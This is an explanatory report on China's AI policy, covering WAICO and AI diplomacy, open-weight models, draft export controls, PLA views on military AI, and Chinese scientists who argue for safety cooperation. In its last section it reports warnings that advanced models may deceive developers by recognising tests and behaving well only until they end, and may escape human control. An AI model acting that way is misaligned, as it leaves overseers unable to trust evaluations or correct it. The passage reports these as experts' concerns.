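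The leaders could also change their minds. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* by Singer and Sheehan (2025) finds that Chinese AI policy has moved in cycles since 2017, following the leaders' view of how China's technology and economy compare with those of other countries. Some people in China already want more urgency. Zhou (2026), in *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'*, reported an academic's warning in July that China must not lose the competition, and that a decline in China's power might even affect its leverage over Taiwan. If an American laboratory automated most of its own research and pulled clearly ahead, advisers who doubt that AGI is near would find it much harder to defend a policy built around adoption.

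## How does China use AI to gain influence abroad?

China can use AI to gain influence abroad without reaching AGI first, if other governments turn to it for models, training and rules. Since 2023 its diplomats have proposed principles, then plans, and then an international organisation, all aimed mainly at developing countries. Meanwhile, Chinese companies have given away models that anyone can run. In October 2026 the Commerce Ministry drafted export controls on AI, which complicated that offer.

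### From principles to an organisation

Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an analysis by a European standards office in China, highlights two of the initiative's principles: respect for each country's sovereignty over its use of AI, and developing AI as a global public good under the United Nations so that poorer countries do not fall further behind. The promise to poorer countries gives their governments a reason to listen. Any government, including China's, can also cite the sovereignty principle in response to foreign criticism of how it uses AI at home.

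In 2024 China promoted a UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building, which means giving poorer countries the training, equipment and institutions to use AI for themselves. The Assembly adopted it by consensus, meaning that no country forced a vote, not even the United States. This was a diplomatic success, but other governments gave up very little by agreeing because such resolutions are not binding. China published its own action plan on capacity-building the same year.

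At the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to Fudan University, more than 1,500 leading figures from 73 countries and regions attended. China also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, whose 13 points range from infrastructure to norms for using AI, according to Thome. Earlier conferences had featured Americans such as Elon Musk and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Thome notes that they were absent from the July 2026 conference, where UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave an opening address and Xi announced that WAICO now existed.

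*China’s Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes China as turning from infrastructure and technical standards towards remaking the norms and institutions of AI governance. *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that as China's regulatory approach spreads, Chinese companies will find it easier to export their models and American companies will face higher costs. This is plausible, since a company already complies with foreign rules that resemble the ones at home. But the forecast depends on other governments copying Chinese rules, which signing a declaration does not oblige them to do.

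### WAICO's members and powers

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Foreign Minister Wang Yi signing for China, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The organisation will be based in Shanghai. Representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam also signed on 31 July in front of China's assistant foreign minister, as Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records. By 7 August the organisation had 37 members, according to SESEC.

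| Region | Signed on 16 July | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (with Russia) | China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Laos, Cambodia, Myanmar, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Oman | Iran, Vietnam, Brunei |
| Africa | South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia, Algeria, Senegal, Zambia, Mozambique, Cameroon, Lesotho, Congo (Brazzaville) | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
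| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

In November a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, put the number of founding members at 38 without naming the newest, according to Xinhua.

SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that the 37 WAICO countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, though China alone accounts for well over a third of the group's population. India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, the United States and all EU members are absent. Rivalry with China explains the US absence better than Washington's hostility to AI regulation, since WAICO has not regulated anything so far. Ludovika, a Hungarian university's website, cites that hostility as the US reason and attributes the EU's absence to its own binding law.

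The agreement gives WAICO a Council of member states, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. WAICO may deal only with civilian AI, according to an article-by-article analysis by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. Its functions are to run a platform that matches supply and demand among members, help them build capacity, coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards, encourage open-source development, and work with the UN and other organisations. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the post-Soviet states' communications body, puts technical standards and interoperability first among these functions, whereas Chinese officials usually lead with help for developing countries.

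These are mostly powers to bring people together. Magliveras thinks that WAICO could still adopt legally binding principles and that the UN would find them hard to ignore, since its own work on AI is unlikely to lead to a treaty. But members as different as Brazil, Iran and Serbia would first have to accept those principles, and WAICO promises to respect national sovereignty.

The voting rules do not give China a veto. The Council tries to reach consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. A quorum is two-thirds of all members, so with 38 members, 18 votes could pass a decision at a meeting of 26. China's influence is more likely to come from hosting the headquarters, proposing projects and helping to pay for them.

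Members will pay annual contributions on the Universal Postal Union's scale, which sorts countries into classes. WAICO may also take money from other governments, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from cooperative projects. A Chinese AI company could therefore help fund an organisation that also matches buyers with sellers. The Council has to approve each outside contribution, and donors may not distort WAICO's purposes. How strictly members apply these limits will depend on financial rules they have yet to write.

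The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to its published decision, and Guo said China was the first country to do so. On 18 November Vesti, a Russian state news site, reported that Russia's government had also accepted it and would notify Beijing. That leaves at most one more ratification, so WAICO could begin work with only three members. If two members vote, a two-thirds majority requires both votes, although Magliveras reckons that one could carry a decision. An organisation of three countries would also have little claim to represent the developing world.

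The chair's powers, the budget and the share each country will pay remain unknown. WAICO was still settling its leadership when SESEC wrote in August, and in November Guo was still speaking of getting the organisation operating.

### What Xi promised, and what has arrived

The day after the signing, Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, made three pledges to developing countries for the next five years:

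- China will provide 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes.
- It will develop centres for cooperation on AI applications with six groupings: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS.
- It will enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a weather-warning system that runs on AI.

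The training is modest, with 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world. Even if WAICO's other 37 members took all of them, each would get about 27, though that could still matter to a small ministry with few technical staff. The warning system may do more good, because a country can use it without training its own AI researchers. The centres are the hardest to judge, since Xi gave no sites or budgets for them. They could also reach countries outside WAICO, such as India, which belongs to both BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation.

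There is little public evidence of delivery. In his November statement, Guo discussed members, ratification and plans for practical cooperation, but gave no count of people trained, centres opened or warning systems installed. He was answering a question about ratification, and four months is a short time for a five-year programme, so the omission does not prove that nothing has happened.

These are also China's own promises, which it could have kept without a new organisation. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, writes in the institute's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that WAICO so far appears mostly to bring together AI activities that China already carried out with individual countries. If she is right, counting projects under WAICO's name will overstate what it has added. A better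 test is whether a country such as Kenya gets help that it could not have got directly from China.

### Why free models help

Open-weight models reach foreign users faster than any of this. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot release theirs under MIT licences, according to *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng 2026), a report for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. These licences let anyone alter, distribute and sell a model. A university in Addis Ababa could train one further on Amharic texts without the Chinese developer's permission. Users can also keep their data on their own computers, which matters to a hospital or a tax office.

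Figures from Hugging Face and OpenRouter show that developers used Chinese models heavily in 2026. But those figures cover developers worldwide, so they are weak evidence of how many public services in Africa or Latin America run on Chinese AI.

An organisation that uses a free AI model can still depend on another company to run it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any other open model at its release, according to *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Even if compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, it would take up 1.4 terabytes, about the combined memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Most organisations in poor countries cannot buy and maintain such equipment, but they can use a smaller model or rent a large one from a company that has the chips.

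Paul Triolo told Zheng that the main contest is over which parts of the Chinese and American AI systems developing countries adopt. He thinks China has a significant advantage because its costs are lower and Huawei and others have already built digital infrastructure in many of these countries. Blablová similarly expects Chinese norms and standards to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents, which would make a Huawei data centre more important to Chinese influence than anything the WAICO Council adopts.

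In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China calls the popularity of Chinese open models a rare opportunity "to cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack", meaning the chips, cloud services and software under an application. Di Dongsheng's call to win over third countries has a similar aim. But this is Schaefer's interpretation of the strategy, while Xi himself argues for open source on the grounds that everyone gains by sharing.

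Giving models away also has drawbacks for China. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, argues in the CEIAS collection that companies cannot charge a lasting premium for something anyone can copy. Chinese AI companies may therefore lead in technology without earning enough to keep going. Schaefer adds that larger models cost more to train, which tempts companies to keep them closed, and that releasing stronger models is riskier. She read Xi's July speech as a sign that China was not yet ready to give up open source.

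### The draft export controls

Three months later, on 16 October 2026, the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including technologies for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) sets out the main terms.

| How Chinese AI reaches a foreign user | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
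| As technology already public through open-source releases or papers | Exempt |
| As another open-source export of a listed technology | Simplified licensing |
| As a restricted model that someone deploys overseas | Covered |

The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk reports that until a final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

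Under these terms, foreigners would find it easier to rent the most sensitive Chinese AI from a Chinese company than to run it on a server in Nairobi or Jakarta. Renting fits poorly with the promise of sovereignty, because a country that rents a model relies on the supplier to keep the service running and usually sends the supplier its data. In August Blablová wrote that China might seem the more predictable partner because American policy on foreign access to models kept changing. These terms weaken that selling point, because governments now have to watch for changes in Chinese policy too.

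The exemptions limit the damage. China gives up nothing by exempting existing releases, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The simplified licence is a bigger concession, but its value depends on how quickly the ministry grants it and how often it refuses. Even if the ministry nearly always agrees, a company that needs official permission to publish its next model is no longer free to give it away.

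The ministry's reasons for wanting these powers are harder to establish. In July, when the media were reporting possible limits on open models, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS wrote in the DigiChina forum that it was unclear whether the limits stemmed from concern about how AI systems behave or about technology leaking abroad. The draft is consistent with either concern. A provider can watch how customers use a hosted model and cut off those who misuse it, which it cannot do once the weights are on someone else's machine. Keeping the weights in China also keeps foreign competitors from studying them.

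In his July speech, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a phrase aimed at American restrictions. His officials can reply that a short list with exemptions for open source does not overstretch the concept. American officials similarly defend their chip controls as narrow limits on a few sensitive products.

China therefore seems to support openness only while it is useful. The government has not abandoned openness, since it gave open source special treatment in the draft that it could have left out. But a government committed to openness as a principle would not ask for the power to license it. The government's response to the first application to publish a model stronger than any already available will be a better guide than the draft, which may change.

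### Help, dependence and votes

Favourable accounts of China's programme start from the fact that most countries have no frontier AI laboratories. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, argues that Chinese offers to protect developing countries from exclusion probably carry more weight in such places. Policy Circle's *China's AI strategy is built for the world beyond America* also finds the offer "well matched to the complaints" of developing countries. Their governments can benefit from low prices, models they can adapt and a seat in the organisation, whatever China's reasons for offering them.

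In the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, argues that China's idea of cyber sovereignty means, in practice, deference to state control of information. He thinks WAICO can make Chinese practice seem normal without replacing existing institutions, by training officials, convening governments and setting standards. Members can then promote that practice in more influential forums. This is plausible but takes years, and Caster calls China's bid for leadership more aspirational than impactful for now. Some members restricted information long before WAICO existed, so laws like China's in those countries would not be evidence of Chinese influence.

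Costigan has doubts about the promise to respect other countries' choices. Taiwan is developing a language model from its own government data and minority languages to reduce its dependence on Chinese models, and she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that. But Beijing claims Taiwan as Chinese territory, so a fairer test would be how it treated a WAICO member that wanted to replace Chinese models with its own.

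Blablová also expects WAICO to give China a lasting group of supporters for its positions at the UN. WAICO's 38 members are about a fifth of the UN's 193, too few to pass a General Assembly resolution alone. Cuba, Belarus and Russia already tended to side with China before WAICO existed. The votes of Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa will better show whether WAICO makes a difference, because these countries have more reason to keep on good terms with several powers.

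Recipient governments describe their reasons in practical, rather bland terms. Ethiopia's technology ministry said that WAICO membership reflected the country's "growing commitment to artificial intelligence, digital transformation and international technology cooperation", according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). The statement, which reached foreign readers through Chinese state media, is reliable evidence of what Ethiopia wanted to say in public, but not of what Ethiopian companies or users think of Chinese AI.

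Kazakhstan's government has been more specific, saying in the draft agreement it put out for public comment that joining would give it a place to exchange good practice, build capacity and narrow the technological gap. According to Elgeldina's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*, the ministry for AI foresaw no negative economic or legal consequences. Public comment closed on 15 July, one day before the signing. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev then went to Shanghai and praised China's "remarkable achievements" in AI, according to the presidential website's account, *The Head of State addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Akorda, 2026).

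Three weeks earlier, on 25 June, Kazakhstan's AI minister was in Washington, signing the country's accession to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals, and a joint statement on an AI partnership, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). Kazakhstan has therefore joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, which analysts often present as rivals. A government that can use each supplier's offer to bargain with the other is harder to make dependent, and it has less reason to vote as either would like.

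## How do Chinese military thinkers see AI?

The Politburo's published summaries on AI leave out the military, but the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the main part of China's armed forces, has its own newspaper, universities and journals, and its officers often write about AI. Their central idea is "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争), in which AI sorts battlefield information, advises commanders or decides for them, and steers unmanned weapons. The PLA had published no official guidance on the idea by June 2024, when Bresnick (2024) judged the vagueness to be deliberate in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a CSET study.

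### From machines to information to AI

The PLA describes its modernisation as three overlapping stages. Xu Qiliang, then a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, gave the official history in a *People's Daily* article, translated in Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines*. In the 1950s the army mainly sought mechanisation, which meant acquiring modern weapons. From the 1990s it also sought "informatization", the use of networks and data to connect those weapons. Bassler and Noon (2021) trace this second stage to the 1991 Gulf War, when the PLA saw what networked American forces could do.

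The third stage grows out of the second. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) explain the logic in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND. Large numbers of modern weapons and sensors produce more information than people can handle, so the PLA needs AI to manage it, speed up decisions and coordinate the different services.

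China's official language about war changed quickly. In its 2015 defence white paper, the government told the PLA to prepare for "informatized local wars". Xi told the 2017 Party Congress to speed up military intelligentization, and the 2019 white paper added that "intelligentized warfare is on the horizon". NIDS (2022), the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, regards that change between the white papers as the arrival of a new concept of war. In 2020 Xi put intelligentization alongside the two older stages in the PLA's plan to become a world-class force by mid-century.

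### How a weaker force hopes to overtake

Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors "on the curve". The phrase comes from motor racing, where a bend gives the car behind a chance to pass. American advantages in ships, aircraft and satellites, which took decades to build, may count for less if the nature of war changes.

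In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) found the fullest version of this argument in the *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper. Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, read all of the roughly 370 military theory articles it published in 2023, of which 132 discussed AI. Several start from the maxim that "first-class armies design war, second-class armies respond to war", reasoning that an army that invents a new way of fighting can choose one that suits its strengths. One writer suggests that many problems of conventional war might disappear the way London's manure problem did. The city once had 300,000 horses and no idea what to do with their manure, until the motor car made the problem irrelevant.

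New military theories have both succeeded and failed in the past. In 1940 France had more and better tanks than Germany, but it used them to support infantry and lost to an army with a newer theory. Takagi also recalls the strategists of the 1920s who thought bombers alone could win wars. They underestimated how much defenders would adapt, with radar and anti-aircraft guns.

The argument's main weakness is that the United States faces the same change in warfare. The change helps China only if the PLA adapts faster, and the Chinese defence experts Bresnick studied generally believed the Americans were ahead in military AI. Some of the optimism also rests on poor reasoning. One argument in the *PLA Daily* was that because AI had outscored 90% of candidates in the American bar exam, it had a good chance of surpassing most military commanders. The comparison is weak because an exam has fixed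 questions and no opponent trying to deceive the candidate.

### What the PLA is buying

The PLA's purchasing notices are the best public evidence of what it does in practice. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices that included a price add up to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 per contract. That total is a tiny part of an annual military budget of several hundred billion dollars. The number of awards rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

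Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work. State-owned companies and research institutions with ties to the defence sector still made up 11 of the 15 biggest contract winners. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership, though some of these probably have undisclosed state ties.

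*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 of the PLA's AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years. The PLA asked for software to forecast unrest and political tension from news and social media, tools to advise commanders, cyber defences, facial recognition, and systems for making and detecting deepfakes. In some requests, it named DeepSeek's models or chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Budgets were mostly small and deadlines were often only three to six months, so the PLA was probably trying out many ideas cheaply.

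These numbers need care:

- A request shows what the PLA wanted. It does not show that a company delivered it, that it worked or that any unit uses it.
- Both collections leave out secret purchases, which may well include the most important ones.
- The researchers defined "AI-related" broadly enough to include virtual-reality platforms and data-collection systems, and they did not count the requests by purpose.
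- The requests are no longer online, and the study does not cite them individually, so other researchers cannot easily check the interpretation.
- The data end in December 2024, although the second study came out in 2026.

A March 2026 article by the same three researchers covers three years of requests. It describes similarly broad experiments, including unmanned combat vehicles, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

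### Doctrine and practice

To compare theory with practice, Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 journal articles and press pieces from January 2024 to July 2025, drawing on 16 journals in which PLA researchers publish. They then looked for reports of units using AI. Their results and the purchasing notices show that practice lags furthest behind the most ambitious parts of the theory.

| Use of AI | What PLA writers expect | Public evidence |
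|---|---|---|
| Supplies and maintenance | Forecasts of demand and breakdowns, later robot deliveries | Reports from several regions of units managing supplies with AI |
| Training | Realistic simulated opponents and better training plans | Many articles and news reports |
| Command | AI first advises, then drafts plans, and eventually dominates decisions | Many requests for prototypes, but no public evidence of faster decisions |
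| Groups of unmanned weapons | Machines coordinate with little human direction | Parade displays and concepts, but no confirmed results |

The PLA has also reorganised, creating an Information Support Force in April 2024 to run its networks. The force got its own university in June 2025. That September the PLA paraded unmanned ground vehicles, drones and autonomous aircraft through Beijing. A parade can show that a vehicle exists, but it is a poor test of whether the software can work without a human operator. Claims about performance can rest on even weaker evidence. Cheung, McReynolds and colleagues (2025), in *China Brief*, relay a report that a new Chinese drone had launched a swarm of 200 smaller ones in Syria, but their source is a page on Baijiahao, a platform where anyone can publish.

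China has not fought a major war since 1979, so the PLA has little combat data of its own and studies other countries' wars closely. Cheung and colleagues found that Chinese experts disagreed about the lesson of the war in Ukraine. Some wanted to put AI at the centre of future forces, while others saw it as a supplementary tool, for example to help people identify drones. According to Liu's *South China Morning Post* report, *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*, a *PLA Daily* commentary later called the American and Israeli campaign against Iran a "turning point" because it used AI at every stage of operations. The *PLA Daily* urged the PLA to adopt AI faster, so the Iran war seems to have strengthened the case for putting AI at the centre.

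### The PLA's own doubters

Chinese officers seem to see obstacles to military AI as well as benefits, although foreign readers sometimes assume they see only the benefits. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, and 59 of them discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, and most of the rest came from the defence industry and civilian universities.

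Their most basic worry is that the systems are unreliable. Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, and an enemy could corrupt the data it learns from. Several authors feared that such systems would kill civilians or fire on their own side. Others thought that fast cyberattacks, or autonomous weapons aimed at nuclear forces, could start or escalate a war. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick also counted recommendations for improvement as signs of weakness. That is sensible, but engineers everywhere recommend more work in their own field, so the method may overstate the problems.

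Takagi found similar fears in the *PLA Daily* in 2023. Writers warned that unmanned weapons could act against their operators' intentions or strike first by accident, and that fighting could outpace political leaders and escalate out of control.

Wang and colleagues, however, found very little about escalation or uncontrolled AI in their later sample. The writers they read worried about practical failures, such as models that invent facts, hidden "back doors" in software, and "information cocoons" in which officers see only what the system shows them. PLA writers may have lost interest in the larger dangers, or moved the discussion into classified journals. The samples also differ, because Takagi read pages devoted to military theory, while many of the 16 journals in the later sample publish engineering research, where an essay on how wars escalate would be out of place. The scarcity of such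 discussion is therefore weak evidence that the PLA ignores escalation.

When writers in the later sample do raise the subject, they may blame someone else. Shi Haiming and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology warned in 2024 that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country" to intervene abroad. In Chinese usage, that term usually means the United States. The same reasoning would apply to China, since any government may use force more readily when fewer of its own soldiers are at risk.

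### A party army and machines that decide

The PLA has another reason to be cautious about AI. It serves the Communist Party rather than the state, and the Party controls it through people. Political commissars serve alongside commanders, Party committees make the main decisions, and officers who seem disloyal can lose their careers. These methods do not work on machines. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College made the related point in 2024 that AI models cannot take responsibility for actions, so their users need clear lines of accountability. If a system chose targets faster than commanders could follow, it might make a decision about war and peace that the Party reserves for itself.

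The PLA's public position is that humans plan and AI executes. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) describes a *PLA Daily* article in favour of this arrangement, in which machines analyse data and suggest options while commanders make the final decision. Xi took a similar position on nuclear weapons in November 2024, when he and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use them.

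The leadership also has a motive to rely more on machines. The PLA has long complained of "five incapables" among its officers, including an inability to judge a situation, understand orders from above or handle surprises. Probasco and colleagues think this distrust makes tools that advise commanders especially attractive to the PLA. Such tools could also strengthen central control by letting headquarters see what a distant unit sees and compare the officer's choice with the machine's. An officer who overrules the machine and fails will have to explain why, so many may simply approve its suggestions, which would make the final human decision required by the doctrine largely a formality.

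How far these political worries shape policy is uncertain. Wang and colleagues found no PLA article specifically about making AI "politically reliable", although civilian regulators issued several rules on AI-generated content in the same period. They suggest that the PLA may take the loyalty of its systems for granted. The idea that the PLA, as a party army, fears machines that make decisions is consistent with how it works, but it is largely an inference.

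### The weapons China would ban

China has taken part for years in talks on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016), it supported a legally binding protocol on them. In a working paper for the same talks, China (2022) proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

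- It is lethal.
- It is fully autonomous, so no human can intervene while it operates.
- Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It evolves, learning by itself and expanding its abilities beyond what humans expect.

A weapon must have all five characteristics to fall under the ban. A drone that picked and attacked its own targets would escape it if an operator could switch the drone off, or if its software did not keep learning. *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, contrasts this set of conditions with a proposal to outlaw any lethal weapon that operates completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. China's paper also describes its list as "not limited to" these characteristics. If every characteristic is required, adding more would narrow the ban further.

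Critics argue that such a ban would barely constrain China. No sensible army wants a weapon that it can neither aim nor stop, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for military law at West Point, argues that a weapon lacking even one of the five traits remains permitted as long as it has "appropriate" human involvement. That leaves the PLA free to develop most of the autonomous systems its theorists describe.

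There is a case for China's narrow ban. The proposal would also require acceptable weapons to stay under human control and comply with the laws of war. A narrow ban may also be the only kind that major powers will sign. China cites the protocol on blinding lasers as a model, and that protocol succeeded partly because it covers only weapons designed to blind people, not other military lasers. The case for China's approach depends on how strict the requirements for acceptable weapons would be. The proposal does not settle whether "human control" means approving each attack or merely being able to call a weapon back.

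The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a stronger rule. China's *Working paper* (2025), addressed to the members that November, says the convention plays an "irreplaceable role". A year later, their review conference in Geneva failed to open treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and that the members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of uncertain legal status. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attribute the result to American and Russian opposition. China can therefore say that others blocked negotiations, but the outcome also spared it from deciding whether to accept a ban wider than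 its own.

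## Who in China argues for safety cooperation, and what do they say?

Some PLA writers fear that a weapon could act against its operators' intentions. A small group of Chinese scientists, scholars and former diplomats have a broader fear, which Chinese texts call 失控, or loss of control: people may one day be unable to direct or stop advanced AI systems at all. They also worry about what criminals and terrorists could do with AI, and they want China to work on these dangers with other countries, including the United States. Six of the most active hold these posts:

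| Name | Post | Connections |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao (姚期智) | Dean of Tsinghua University's College of AI; China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize | Received a public letter of praise from Xi |
| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College and of the Institute for AI International Governance, both at Tsinghua | Advises the State Council; chaired the committee that wrote the 2021 ethical norms |
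| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Sits on the same committee |
| Fu Ying | Head of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy | Former vice-minister of foreign affairs |
| Zhou Bowen | Director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Runs a state-backed laboratory |
| Xiao Qian | Deputy director of Fu Ying's centre | Takes part in unofficial talks with American experts |

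*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews, calls several of these advocates "policy entrepreneurs", people who use their connections to get an idea into policy. They have better access to policymakers than most Chinese academics, but the study also describes their view as a minority position in a policy world focused mainly on growth.

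### What they are afraid of

Yao talks publicly about human extinction, including at official events in China. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he said people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. He thought the destruction could come from the machines or from malicious people using them.

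By June 2025 Yao had a more specific worry. "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people," he said, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by MIRI, an American institute that studies the risk of extinction from AI. Deception matters because developers judge a model largely by testing it, and passing a test proves very little if the model can recognise the test and behave well until it is over.

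Zeng Yi is more concerned about what goals a superintelligent system would have. He told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI could cause human extinction in both the short and the long term, and that nobody had yet given superintelligence a practical reason to protect people. In a March 2024 interview, he said such a system would see humans the way humans see ants. The comparison is imperfect because engineers, unlike ants, will have some influence over the values of what they create. Zeng would presumably reply that they do not yet know how to use that influence reliably.

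Xue Lan sorts the dangers of AI into malicious use, loss of control and effects on society as a whole. He told the *People's Daily* in July 2026 that loss of control was the most concerning. In the same interview, translated by Pekingnology, he warned that people may hand their thinking over to AI out of convenience, which he called "cognitive offloading". He insisted that people must never delegate value judgements to AI. People could hand over their thinking even to a system that follows instructions, so better control over AI would not prevent this.

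Xue also said that developers must avoid reaching the point where AI keeps improving itself without human engineers. His position conflicts with the work of Chinese laboratories that were openly pursuing self-improvement by the end of 2026, unless they keep people involved in the process.

Zhou Bowen approaches safety as an engineer. His "AI-45° Law" holds that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, which would appear on a graph as a 45-degree line. He and his colleagues describe three layers of safety work. In the first, training makes a model behave roughly as intended. In the second, people gain ways to inspect and correct it, and in the third, the model learns to check its own actions against human values. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay from early 2026, finds that this scheme identifies areas of research but doesn't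 give a detailed plan. It also expresses doubt that SafeWork-R1, which Zhou's laboratory presents as a model with safety built in, was trained very differently from other models.

But Zhou has a large laboratory, and the essay credits it with much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing frontier risks and tested Chinese and foreign models against it. They used testing software from the British government's AI institute, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

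Fu Ying and Xiao Qian, who have foreign policy backgrounds, spend more time on the politics. In a February 2025 newspaper article, Fu Ying wrote that geopolitical tension was casting a shadow over scientific collaboration, and asked the major AI powers to keep catastrophic risks separate from their other disputes. She also disagreed with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, who had warned against publishing the weights of increasingly powerful models. Fu Ying conceded that open models might be easier to misuse, but argued that openness helps people find problems. Openness does help people find many bugs, but a fix does not reach copies that someone has already downloaded and modified for an attack.

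Xiao thinks China and the United States should start by cooperating against the misuse of AI by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) proposes a list of critical infrastructure that both countries would protect and voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Neither government wants a criminal gang to shut down its hospitals, so they can cooperate on this without first agreeing about superintelligence.

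Xiao's other main concern is that one government might mistake an accident for an attack. If an AI system in one country disrupted a power grid in the other, leaders might have little time to find out whether anyone had ordered it. Xiao therefore wants each government to name emergency contacts for AI incidents. The danger of such a mistake comes from the rivalry itself, and it could arise with systems much less capable than the ones Yao and Zeng Yi describe.

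The group disagrees most over how much Washington is to blame. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, published just before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, blames American talk of "winning the AI race" for making cooperation harder. By September Xiao was also asking Washington to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before talks, which would benefit China even if the talks achieved nothing. Xiao also criticised Beijing for not setting out a clear public agenda for the talks. Yao's and Zeng Yi's warnings do not depend on American policy, since a model that deceives its developers is dangerous whether or not its chips are under export controls.

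### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

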